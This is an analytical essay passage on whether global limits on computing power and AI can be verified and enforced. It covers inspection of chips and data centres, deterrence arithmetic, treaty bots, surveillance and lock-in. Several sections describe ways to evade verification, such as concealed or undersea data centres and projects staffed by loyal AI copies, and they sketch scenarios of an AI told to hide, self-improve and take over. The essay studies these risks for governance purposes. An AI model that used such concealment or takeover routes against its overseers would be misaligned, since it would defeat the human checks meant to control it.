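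Some binding laws on AI don't cap computing power. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose systems that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, but it doesn't forbid training them. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, a binding treaty about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, sets no ceiling on computation.

American export controls come closer to a real limit. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the most advanced chip Chinese buyers can get under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* describes new rules from 16 November that aim to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. These controls have legal force, but they are not a global limit, because the United States imposes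 them on its rivals and does not cap its own computing.

The United States and China have also reached some understandings about AI, but none restricts how much either country may compute. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The emergency mechanism that officials had discussed was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). After the two presidents met in Shenzhen that month, the US Treasury secretary said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

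Talks on autonomous weapons, a narrower subject, show how hard it is to get a binding rule. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) describes the negotiations among 128 states. Nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty, but the talks require consensus, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. On 21 November the states agreed to work towards an accord by 2028 and left open whether it would have legal force.

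Other recent agreements are declarations or voluntary pledges. The San Francisco Declaration, which the United States and nine partners signed in November, aims to secure computing power rather than limit it. The signatories commit to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology and to protect supply chains. The Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge encourages low-emission energy and more efficient data centres. Discover Magazine's *A Global Pledge to Combat the Environmental Impact of AI* (2026) reports that the pledge's signatories include 11 governments, but not the United States or China.

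## Whether a limit can be checked and enforced without a supreme authority

An inspector enforcing a ban on torment would have to know what a computer is doing, which is hard to tell from the outside. In a 2013 LessWrong discussion of whole brain emulation, one commenter pointed out that outsiders can see how much energy and network capacity someone uses, but not which code they run. An owner could buy hardware for a legal purpose and switch to an illegal one later, or secretly build custom chips that report a legal program while running another. Inspectors would therefore have to check the hardware too. With advanced nanotechnology, this might mean checking the arrangement of atoms in all the matter that anyone controls, so the commenter thought only a singleton would be stable.

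The other side thought that catching offenders often enough to deter most others would suffice. If emulations shared a network, someone who made a dozen illegal copies would suddenly use much more of it, and others would notice. The first commenter answered that the copies might make better use of resources the offender already had, and that an offender who escaped notice might gain enormously.

### How likely detection has to be

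Both sides can be right, because the chance of detection needed to deter a violation depends on what the violator stands to gain. Let *G* be the violator's gain if undetected, *F* its loss if detected, and *p* the chance of detection. The violator's expected gain is (1 − *p*)*G* − *pF*, while a party that complies gets zero. Complying is therefore at least as good as violating when *p* is at least *G*/(*G* + *F*).

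If *G* equals *F*, a 50% chance of detection is enough. If *G* is 99 times *F*, the chance has to be 99%.

| Violation | *G* | *F* | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm illegally copies a worker | $1 million | $9 million fine | 10% |
| One of two equal powers tries to seize everything | 50% of all resources | 50% | 50% |
| A power with 1% of resources tries to seize everything | 99% of all resources | 1% | 99% |

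When the gain is modest, enforcers can make up for poor detection with a heavier penalty. Most breaches of labour rules are like this. So is torment for amusement, which doesn't make the owner any stronger. Penalties work much less well against a decisive violation, such as secretly building an AI system that can overpower everyone, because a cheat can't lose more than everything it has. (The 99% assumes that an undetected attempt always succeeds. If it succeeded one time in ten and failure cost nothing, the figure would be 91%.)

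Some agents will cheat whatever the risk. If 100 fanatics try to seize power and enforcers have a 99% chance of stopping each one, there is still a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, which would end the limit. A sadist who evades enforcers harms the minds on his own computers, but the limit survives. Inspectors are also more likely to catch him the longer he continues, since a 10% chance of detection each year adds up to 65% over ten years, while an attempt to seize power might take only a few months.

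### Rules that hold without a ruler

The ecologist Garrett Hardin assumed that only a state could stop people from ruining a shared resource, either by managing it or by enforcing private ownership. Assadi cites the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who found many exceptions. At Alanya, where the fishers rotate through numbered spots, anyone who takes the wrong spot gains only a better day's catch, and the fisher whose turn it is will probably notice at once. Farmers in Switzerland and Japan have protected common land without a state for centuries, and farmers in Spain and the Philippines have shared scarce water.

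*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, lists the conditions that Ostrom found helpful: small groups, clear boundaries, an ability to monitor, and penalties that increase with the offence. A handful of powers with large, declared data centres might meet these conditions, but ten billion owners of private computers would not.

The campaign against CFCs involved far more parties than a fishery does, but they gained little by cheating, and cheating left evidence in the shared atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again without a world authority having to search the factories first. Computation is harder to monitor this way because it releases only heat, which is the same whatever the program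 does.

Repeated dealings can also keep an agreement going. Suppose two powers each earn 3 units a year while they cooperate. If one cheats, it earns 5 units that year, and afterwards both earn 1 unit a year forever. Let *d* be the value of next year's income relative to this year's. Cooperation is then worth 3/(1 − *d*) and cheating is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*), so cooperation is at least as good if *d* is at least one half. As Dasdan notes, results of this kind assume that the parties are patient, that they will keep meeting, and that each can see what the other does. (Later versions of the theory allow for imperfect observation.) A decisive violation breaks the assumption that they will keep meeting, because the loser can no longer retaliate.

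The political scientist James Fearon identified two obstacles that can keep even rational states from making bargains that would benefit them both. One is private information. If two states knew each other's strength, they could agree on who would probably win a war and divide the disputed resources accordingly. But a state may be unable to prove its strength without weakening itself. Assadi gives the example of the United States, which might find it hard to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike, because the evidence could help an enemy destroy them. Similarly, a power that opened its computers to inspectors to prove it was obeying a limit could give away its best AI system.

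Fearon's other obstacle is that states may be unable to commit to a bargain. If two states agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a war, the other could hand over 60% of the disputed resources to avoid fighting. But the favoured state would then be stronger, and nothing would stop it from demanding more. A limit on computing power has the same weakness if one party's permitted work makes it stronger than the others, since that party can then ask for better terms or leave.

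Cryptography might reduce the problem of private information. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so an owner might prove that a computer had complied with a rule without showing what it computed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal scheme as one that demonstrates compliance while letting both sides keep their most important secrets. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is hopeful that new tools could do this for governments and firms. But a proof about one computer wouldn't show whether its owner has others.

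### Deposits and treaty bots

To address the commitment problem in environmental treaties, Jon Hovi and his collaborators have proposed that each signatory place a large sum in escrow with a third party and lose it after a violation. If cheating gains 10 units and a cheat who is caught would lose 2 without a deposit, the chance of detection has to be 83% to deter cheating. A deposit of 18 units reduces this to 33%.

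Someone has to hold the deposit, and Assadi notes that cryptographic escrow services already do this without a central operator, though their users so far have mostly been criminals, for instance in ransomware schemes. Powers could also keep valuable hardware in one another's territory, as rulers once exchanged hostages. Neither arrangement would do much to deter a decisive violation. A power with 1% of all resources that deposited everything it owned would still have to face a 99% chance of detection to be deterred, and if it won, it could take the deposit back.

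Bostrom and Shulman have suggested "treaty bots", robots that rivals would build together to enforce an agreement. Once the bots were running, neither side could back out, so each could trust the other's promise. This arrangement would fall short of a singleton only if the makers could still defeat the bots by acting together.

Rivals would also have to trust bots that the other side had helped to design. The Underhanded C Contest asks programmers to write code that looks harmless to expert readers but misbehaves. In 2015 the organisers worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, on a scenario in which two states inspect each other's warheads. A detector would compare each object with a trusted reference and report only "yes" or "no", so inspectors would learn no secrets about the design. The winning program secretly changed how many bytes of the measurement it analysed. An object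 with very little fissile material could then pass as a warhead, and a state could get credit for dismantling warheads it had kept.

Mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification might have prevented this trick, but they would not stop two parties from misunderstanding what the specification allows. A treaty bot would also be far more complicated than a detector, especially if it had to decide whether a digital mind was suffering.

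Some futurists expect AI systems to avoid these difficulties by showing one another their code and rewriting themselves so that they cannot break a promise. Assadi is not fully convinced, because if future systems resemble large versions of today's neural networks, their inner workings may be about as hard for them to read and edit as our brains are for us.

### Finding hidden hardware

Research on verifying agreements about AI gives a more concrete idea of what inspectors could do, though most of it concerns rules on training or deploying large AI systems, not the welfare of digital minds. A starting problem is that AI has no physical signature that shows whether a system will do harm, whereas nuclear inspectors could use one to tell a banned missile from a permitted one. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical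 from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the inspectors' work into three tasks: stopping people from using supervised chips to break the rules, bringing all new chips under supervision, and finding existing chips that are hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

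New chips are the easiest to track, because few firms make the most advanced ones or the memory they need. If tracking failed, states could in principle stop production. Secret factories for the most advanced chips are not feasible at present, but secret production could become feasible if weaker chips were enough to break the limit. Supervised chips can also be controlled, at least as a last resort, because an inspector with physical access can cut the power to the whole building.

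Existing chips have spread widely. Of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips, researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to an owner. Others could probably trace much of the rest, and Koopmanschap and Barten think roughly a million chips would then remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. The facilities Epoch AI located held only 15% of the total, although it looked only for large ones.

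Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. One automated classifier recognised every facility in its sample above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, but missed all the smaller ones. The last two columns of this table assume that the chips run at half their maximum speed and that a digital mind needs 10^15 FLOP per second.

| Hidden site | Appearance from outside | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP | Digital minds it could run |
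|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | Cooling towers on an unusually small building | 28 hours | 10,000 |
| 1,000 H100s | Air-cooled chillers, like those on a hospital or supermarket | 12 days | 1,000 |
| 100 H100s | Fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months | 100 |

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, so even the container could break the ban within a few months. To reach Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP, the container would need more than 300 years and the largest site in the table about three. A higher threshold is much easier to enforce, but it also permits larger training runs.

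These detection figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if operators deliberately conceal them. Their estimate for unconcealed sites rests on a single analysis of public data, so intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records could help with the largest sites, but a 100-kilowatt load looks the same as the loads of millions of ordinary commercial customers.

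*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines in detail whether a state could secretly train a large AI system on 100,000 H100s in sealed capsules on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable. Microsoft ran a capsule of 864 servers off Orkney for two years, and fewer than 1% of them failed.

Maintenance would be much harder in a sealed capsule, where technicians couldn't clean a connector or plug it back in as they can on land. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, 100,000 chips would have one about every half hour. A state would have to install a lot of spare equipment and accept long delays.

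Teague and colleagues think an operating capsule would be hard to detect by its heat unless it lay in shallow, calm water, and only somewhat easier to detect by sound. Outsiders would have a better chance of noticing its construction, because only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables a data centre needs, and commercial ships carry transponders. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheat would be more likely to hide computers underground or in a disguised building on land.

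### Checking what a computer does

Inspectors who find a data centre still have to learn what it runs. Dasdan counts the impossibility of verification among the reasons AI is harder to govern than nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed, they argue that states could eventually check compliance in six largely independent ways.

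Three of these depend on equipment. Security features built into a chip could keep a trustworthy log of its activity. Devices attached to the cables could intercept the data passing between chips. Sensors could measure things like power use, while inspectors rerun parts of the declared work on a computer that both sides trust. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary espionage.

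If each method had an independent 50% chance of detecting a violation, all six together would detect 98.4% of violations. That is almost enough to deter a cheat that stands to gain 99 times what it risks. But only the three methods that depend on people could be ready soon, and with the same odds they would detect 87.5%. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the equipment until engineers make substantial progress.

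Methods that rely on staff to report violations work best against large conspiracies. If each staff member independently has a 1% chance of reporting a violation, a secret project with 500 people has a 99.3% chance of exposure, while one with ten people has less than a 10% chance. These methods would be seriously weaker in a future economy of digital minds, because an owner could staff the whole project with copies of one loyal worker. If one copy would keep quiet, the other 499 probably would too.

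Inspectors may not need to understand everything a data centre does. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe "compute accounting", in which the owner registers what each chip has done and inspectors check the register. The owner then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. In a month of 30 days, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours, and a training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 of them at half speed. If inspectors can explain all but 200,000, no such run took place that month. (They would still have to compare one month with the next, because two months of unexplained hours would be enough.)

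The same 200,000 unexplained hours could contain almost 23 years of a digital mind's experience. A method that reliably enforces a cap on training could therefore miss a great deal of suffering. Baker and colleagues restrict their study to activities that use thousands of chips for months, partly to avoid intruding on small users. They think logs on chips and devices on cables might also reveal small-scale uses, but power sensors could not, because a small violation would fall within the margin of error.

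Scher and Thiergart also discuss attaching a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared program or control which other chips the chip communicates with. It would sit inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. If this worked, it would come close to the hardware inspection that the LessWrong commenter thought necessary, without requiring an inspector in every room.

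| Task | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Track new advanced chips | Feasible while a few firms make them |
| Find an unconcealed site of 10,000 H100s | Mostly feasible |
| Find a concealed site of that size | Uncertain |
| Find a site of 100 H100s from outside | Not feasible without a tip-off |
| Check large declared training runs | Partly feasible through staff and intelligence, with better equipment still in development |
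| Check small computations on private hardware | No tested method |
| Check whether a digital mind is suffering | No accepted test |

### Coalitions, growth and distance

Detection only helps if somebody acts on it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency refer violations to governments, mainly through the UN Security Council, and Baker and colleagues assume a similar division of labour. Without a supreme authority, a coalition of powers would have to enforce the limit, under an agreement to stop any member from cheating.

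Each member of a coalition enforcing the limit would prefer the others to do the fighting. Suppose one of ten equal powers is about to break the limit, which would make each of the others lose 2 units. If stopping it takes 9 units in total, the nine can each give up 1 unit to avoid losing 2. But a member that stays out while the others act avoids the same loss without contributing anything. The coalition could punish members that don't contribute, or have them all pay into a common fund in advance.

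The coalition might also turn on some of its own members. Any six of the ten could defeat the other four and share their resources, which would raise each winner's holdings from 10% of the total to almost 17%. But four of the six could then defeat the other two, three of those four could defeat the fourth, and two of those three could defeat the third, leaving two equal powers with half of the total each. At the outset, every power would have a two in ten chance of being one of those two, so its expected share would be the 10% it already had, minus its losses from four wars. Powers that think this far ahead have a good reason not to turn on other members, unless they are confident of always being on the winning side.

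This balance also depends on the members staying roughly equal. Starting from equality, if one of the ten grew at 3% a year and the others at 2%, it would take about 225 years to become stronger than the other nine combined. In Hanson's fast economy, if one power doubled every month and the others grew 10% more slowly, the same shift would take less than three years. The coalition could then no longer enforce a rule against its strongest member, even though nobody had broken one. To prevent this, the members would have to share their gains or cap each member's total hardware, and the limit would then cover much more than torment or secret training.

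Distance slows a coalition's response to violations. A radio signal takes up to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, an inconvenient but manageable delay, even though a mind running at a thousand times human speed would experience it as about two weeks. News of a violation at the nearest star would take more than four years to reach Earth, and a fleet travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need another 42 years to get there. If the violator's economy doubled every ten years, it would be about 25 times its original size when the fleet arrived. If it doubled every year, the violator would have grown too powerful for the fleet to matter.

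Enforcement in other star systems would therefore have to travel with the settlers. Every expedition could carry treaty bots or inspectors from several rival powers, all able to stop a violation on the spot. If the bots were stronger than the settlers, the settlers might have no way to overrule them, since help from other systems would take decades to arrive. The bots would then be a supreme authority in that system, even though no supreme authority governed all the systems together. Letting the settlers overrule the bots would avoid this, but the rest of civilisation would then have to trust the settlers to keep the limit.

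### Whether near-total supervision is the only stable outcome

One participant in the online discussion of superintelligent hosts said their only model of a stable long-term future was one in which a governing power keeps tenants under near-perfect surveillance. If anyone with an AI system can tell it to hide, improve itself and take over, the most ruthless owners have a reason to do so before someone else does. The attempt could begin underground or elsewhere in the solar system, where inspectors would struggle to find it. On this view, the only safe arrangement would leave no hardware unsupervised.

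This follows if a small hidden computer is enough to defeat everyone else, because the necessary chance of detection is then close to 100% and no deposit or coalition makes much difference. But a smaller computer is still at a disadvantage. A secret site with 10,000 H100s would hold about one two-thousandth of the world's advanced AI chips, so it would need methods about 2,000 times as efficient as everyone else's to match them. Even if it could make its methods three times as efficient every year while the others did not improve theirs, catching up would take about seven years. If the others were also allowed to improve, they might find the same methods first.

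A strict limit on AI research removes some of that protection, because the powers that obey it stop advancing while a cheat continues. This increases the gain from cheating, so deterring it requires a higher chance of detection. Limits on torment or working conditions have less of this effect, since a power can obey them and still build up its defences. They can remain stable even if some violations go undetected, though the victims of those violations get no protection.

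The case for near-total supervision is strong if the technology lets an agent win or destroy everything with a single container of chips. If a decisive attempt needs a large, visible project, ordinary deterrence among several powers could be enough. Nobody knows which will be true in the far future, and better methods tend to make the necessary project smaller.

If near-total supervision proved necessary, it would at best partly pass the tests for falling short of a singleton. A single governing power that supervised everyone would fail them outright, because nobody could overrule it and it could decide anything it liked. Several hosts with different goals would do better on the test of supremacy, because they would still be separate powers. But a host that could see and stop everything its tenants did could also control matters unrelated to the limit. The tenants' right to move to another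 host would restrain it only if the other hosts were willing and able to enforce that right.

Hosts could come closer to passing if they knew less about their tenants. A secure processor might report only whether a computation had broken the agreed rule. Shutting down a computer might also require the consent of several hosts, a safeguard that Baker and colleagues recommend for enforcement tools. A host would then have much less opportunity to exploit what it supervises. But rivals would have to design the machinery together and trust that none of them had secretly altered it, and the winner of the 2015 contest showed how to betray that kind of trust.

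## Risks of abuse and lock-in

If inspectors enforcing a limit can tell whether any computer in the world is being used to torment a digital mind, they can probably also tell whether it is being used to publish an opposition newspaper, do a rival's research or hold a private conversation. Premise 4 claims that the dangers of a global limit are smaller than the harms it prevents. Critics of global control worry mainly that enforcers may abuse their power, that nobody outside may be able to correct them, that the world may stagnate, and that the rule itself may rest on a mistake.

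### Inspectors who become rulers

In a 2008 Econlib post quoting his book chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", Bryan Caplan gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. He fears that exaggerated worries about other catastrophes will be used as an excuse to unite the world, and that unification will turn out to be the greater threat. He draws this lesson from the twentieth century, when countries that waged "total war" on poverty often stifled growth or starved, while many that did nothing slowly became rich.

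A reader of the post pointed out that some protections require very little. People who watch for asteroids wanted only a few tens of millions of dollars for telescopes, computers and cameras. A limit on computing power would require much more. One critic of proposals to control the world's AI chips, who has advised the American government on export controls, compares chips with uranium. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can monitor the uranium without monitoring everyone who uses electricity. Chips have countless legitimate uses. The critic spent months looking for a way to identify only the dangerous uses while keeping the rest private, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

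The difference would be even greater in an economy of digital minds. An official who cut off a digital person's computing power would take away that person's home and job, and perhaps kill them, with a single command. Officials could then punish dissent more easily than any government can today.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher, who support strict controls, count a stable global authoritarian regime among the main risks of advanced AI. They rate their preferred policy, an internationally agreed halt, as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, but "Mid" for harmful lock-in. They give the same lock-in rating to a world where governments mostly leave AI companies alone, and "High" to an American project to win the AI race. So they don't think avoiding controls would make the world much safer from tyranny. These ratings are their own judgements, though, and concern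 a halt to frontier AI. A rule against torment would require inspectors to look much further into private computing.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known argument for accepting such powers comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He imagines, for example, that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Students could then destroy cities, and governments would raid homes for window panes. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which Bostrom regards as luck.

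Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great harm to themselves. Devastation means that at least 15% of the world's population dies, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

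If Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is true, the world may need near-perfect policing, strong global governance, or both. He illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag that records what they do. Software flags suspicious behaviour, and officers at monitoring stations can question the wearer or send a drone. He estimates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

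This argument applies to only some uses of computing power. The ability to trigger vacuum decay, or to take over the world with one container of chips, would be a black ball. The argument doesn't apply to torment, which is terrible for its victims but doesn't devastate civilisation, or to wasteful races, which are mostly a problem of governance. Bostrom notes that authorities don't need to watch everyone when harmful acts are easy to observe and do their damage slowly, because they can hold offenders to account afterwards.

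Bostrom also says that his argument supports only the power to suppress what a very large majority strongly condemns and to settle disputes that could devastate civilisation, not a general power to make states cooperate. This is close to the idea of a narrow limit. However, he adds that, for the purposes of his vulnerable world hypothesis, one superpower strong enough to impose order on everyone else in an emergency would also be sufficient. That superpower would be a singleton, or nearly one. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make people blandly conventional, and he doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh these risks.

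Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* treats the hypothesis as a challenge to political liberty. People often value liberty partly because it speeds up invention, but this would count against liberty if invention could destroy everything. A reader of the same essay on the EA Forum objected that it exaggerates what Bostrom recommends, and pointed out that good vaccines, protective equipment or stronger immune systems could deal with a biological black ball without mass surveillance. Similar defences might protect computers from attack, but they would not help a digital mind held prisoner on someone else's machine.

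In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković adds two proposals to Bostrom's. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, which Ćirković thinks makes it look more random than it is. He suggests that researchers could map which technologies lead to which others and identify the black balls, the technologies that would by default destroy civilization, before anyone invents them. He also suggests opposing totalitarianism to shrink the apocalyptic residual, the people who would like to destroy everything, because he thinks totalitarianism creates many of them. His example is Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth.

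If he is right, repressive surveillance partly defeats its own purpose. If resentment of the system led ten times as many people to attempt attacks, stopping 90% of them would leave the number of successful attacks unchanged, while stopping 99% would still cut it to a tenth. A novel can't establish how large the effect is, but the possibility is a reason to keep inspection as light as enforcing the limit allows.

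### Nobody outside to copy or flee to

When a state adopts a ruinous policy, other states can overtake it or intervene. Its people can emigrate, and those who stay can copy what works elsewhere. Bostrom points out that none of this could happen under a bad singleton, because there would be no other states.

Caplan argued in Econlib (2005) that a totalitarian government lasts only if each generation of leaders believes in it. But as long as freer societies exist, he wrote, it has to expose its future leaders to demoralising outside influences or fall dangerously far behind. He therefore thinks the main political danger is movement towards world government, and the main technological danger is anything that makes succession easier.

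A narrow limit would leave most of this pressure in place. States that shared a ban on torture could still compete over taxes, schools and laws, and people could still move between them. But no country would be allowed to test the limit itself. If a cap on hardware were ten times too strict, nobody could show this by exceeding it without disaster. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it. Enforcers of a cap could similarly license a few places to exceed it under observation, although they couldn't sensibly license torture in the same way.

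Outside influence doesn't always improve a society. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) mentions that Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, and took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Isolation had protected a limit that many people would admire, and contact with stronger outsiders ended it.

Competition also helps people discover what works. Guilds and monopolies have often used rules about quality or safety to keep out newcomers with better methods. A global limit that stops anyone from becoming dangerously strong could have the same effect, because its enforcers would have to restrain new powers before knowing what those powers would do. Some of them would have been harmless, and some would have governed better than the enforcers. To stop harmful competition entirely, the enforcers would have to look for it among firms, cultures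 and even the parts of a single mind, which might leave little room for experiment.

An economy that grows at 1.9% a year instead of 2% will be 39% smaller after 500 years. On the scale of galaxies, however, a delay matters very little. Sandberg calculates that a thousand years of stagnation would set settlers back about as much as travelling a millionth slower. People who lived through those years might die of diseases that faster progress would have cured, but the long-run future would be almost unaffected unless the stagnation was permanent.

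### Mistakes about which minds matter

Until the 1980s, many doctors operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they believed babies hardly felt pain. Practice changed after researchers found that babies who received proper pain relief had fewer complications. The mistake lasted for decades even though babies cry, have nervous systems like ours and grow into people who can talk about pain. Digital minds may give us much less reliable clues about what they feel.

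A rule against suffering has to include some view of what can suffer. If the drafters believe that only living tissue can be conscious, the rule will not protect digital minds, and the owners of those minds can cite it in their defence. If the drafters count every program that reports pain, the rule will outlaw harmless games and fictional characters. It may also set aside hardware for systems that feel nothing. If a fifth of the world's computing power went to such systems, about a fifth of the good lives that the full supply could have supported would never exist.

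A mistaken ban does less harm if people can discover the mistake and lift the ban. Suppose a new kind of mind has a 60% chance of having good lives and a 40% chance of having equally bad ones. Count a good life as +1 and a bad one as −1. Creating these minds now has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per mind, and banning them forever has a value of 0. Finding out first, and creating them only if their lives would be good, has an expected value of 0.6. A temporary ban is therefore better than either alternative, before subtracting what is lost by waiting.

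A ban on creating such minds also prevents the most obvious experiments. Researchers could study simpler systems or work on theory, but they might never settle the question without making at least a few such minds. A careful limit would allow some licensed experiments, even though some of the subjects might suffer.

Better evidence would not settle every disagreement. Two people who agree about what a temporary copy feels may still disagree about whether ending it counts as killing. A global rule has to adopt one of these views or leave the question to local law. If the rule adopts one and nobody can later repeal it, one generation's view binds all later ones.

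### How a goal could last for millions of years

Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution with artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Their claim is about what would be feasible, and they say much less about whether anyone would do it.

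The institution first has to preserve its goal. It could store whole minds, as brain emulations or AI systems, and ask them what the founders would have thought about a case they never imagined. Readers could not learn this from a written constitution. Digital data also need not decay. If each copy of a bit has a chance *q* of flipping before the next check, the probability that a majority of copies will be wrong is about 3*q*² with three copies and 10*q*³ with five. When *q* is one in a million, these probabilities are 3 in a trillion and 1 in 100,000 trillion. Keeping copies in many places would also protect the data from any local disaster.

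Error correction protects the stored mind, but a mind that learns about the world may change its aims. To prevent this, the institution could start the original mind afresh for each important decision. It could brief several copies differently and treat disagreement among them as a warning. Copies that had seen less of the unsettling material could veto anything dangerous. If some argument kept changing minds, the institution could forbid anyone to study it. At the extreme, it could stop philosophy and technology altogether so that no new questions arose.

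AGI would make the most difference to enforcement. Past regimes depended on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might desert or join a coup. AI systems that shared an institution's goal could do all of these jobs. If the institution already had far more economic and military strength than anyone else, it could have AI systems watch every person, and Finnveden and colleagues expect this to take only a small part of a rich economy's output. They are more confident that the institution could preserve data and defeat rebels than that it could keep its AI systems loyal. They also accept that aliens or the eventual exhaustion of usable energy could bring it down.

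Finnveden and colleagues also report an analysis by Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would have ruled for only about four more years without ageing. Longer lives alone would therefore not have made most dictatorships permanent. This complicates Caplan's account of succession, but both could be right, because his claim concerns changes of ideology in the Soviet Union and China. If dictators usually fall for other reasons, such as coups, loyal enforcers would do more to entrench a regime than immortal leaders would.

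A world without a limit might also become impossible to change. If there were a 0.1% chance each year of entering a state that nobody could leave, the chance of having entered one would be 63% after a thousand years and over 99% after five thousand. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of a world in which many independent groups send settlers in different directions, after which global coordination may never again be possible. Waiting until then to adopt a limit could permanently rule one out.

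### How much of this a narrow limit needs

A limit that falls short of a singleton would need only some of the same machinery.

| | Institution that can't be overthrown | Narrow limit that members can repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Stored goal | Minds that can judge any case | A short rule, with people or AI systems to interpret it |
| Enforcers | Loyal whatever anyone else wants | Loyal to the rule until its members change it |
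| Strength | More than everyone else combined | More than any one agent or small coalition |
| What it watches | Weapons, rivals, departures and perhaps ideas | What the rule covers, and departures |
| New technology | May have to stop | Can continue, apart from what the rule forbids |

Finnveden and colleagues use a ban on weapons of mass destruction to show that a stable rule need not be perfect. It might not matter if the enforcers handled some borderline cases differently than their makers would have, as long as they stopped every flagrant violation and rarely interfered with normal life. A ban on the worst kinds of torment could work the same way. A rule against exploitation would be less suitable, because so many cases would be borderline.

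A narrow limit on computing power would make a broader one easier to impose. Much of the work of making an institution stable comes at the start, such as setting up central enforcement of international agreements or constant checks on important AI systems. After that, making the institution last ten times as long may take little extra effort. Finnveden and colleagues think stability could grow gradually in this way, perhaps without anyone ever choosing to lock anything in. For example, governments that would refuse to sign a thousand-year rule might agree to a twenty-year one and keep extending it until it had lasted as long.

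### Safeguards

Dividing authority makes abuse harder. Suppose five hosts each have an independent 2% chance per century of wanting to misuse their powers. If any one of them could do so alone, the chance of misuse would be 9.6% per century. If misuse required three of the five, the chance would fall to about one in 13,000. But hosts that all ran copies of the same AI system might go wrong together, and the chance would then be 2%, the same as for a single host.

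Requiring more hosts to agree also makes legitimate enforcement easier to block. If three of five hosts must approve an action, three refusals are needed to protect a violator, but if all five must approve, one refusal is enough. The number of required votes would have to be high enough to prevent abuse, but not so high that every powerful violator could find an ally able to block enforcement.

A narrow mandate restricts what enforcers may look for, but officials tend to find new uses for powers they already have. In 2008 the council of Poole, an English town, followed a family for about three weeks because officials suspected the parents of lying about their address to get a child into a popular school. The council used a surveillance law that most people associated with terrorism and serious crime. A tribunal later ruled against the council, which it could do because it was independent.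 A global inspectorate would also need courts that it could not appoint or shut down.

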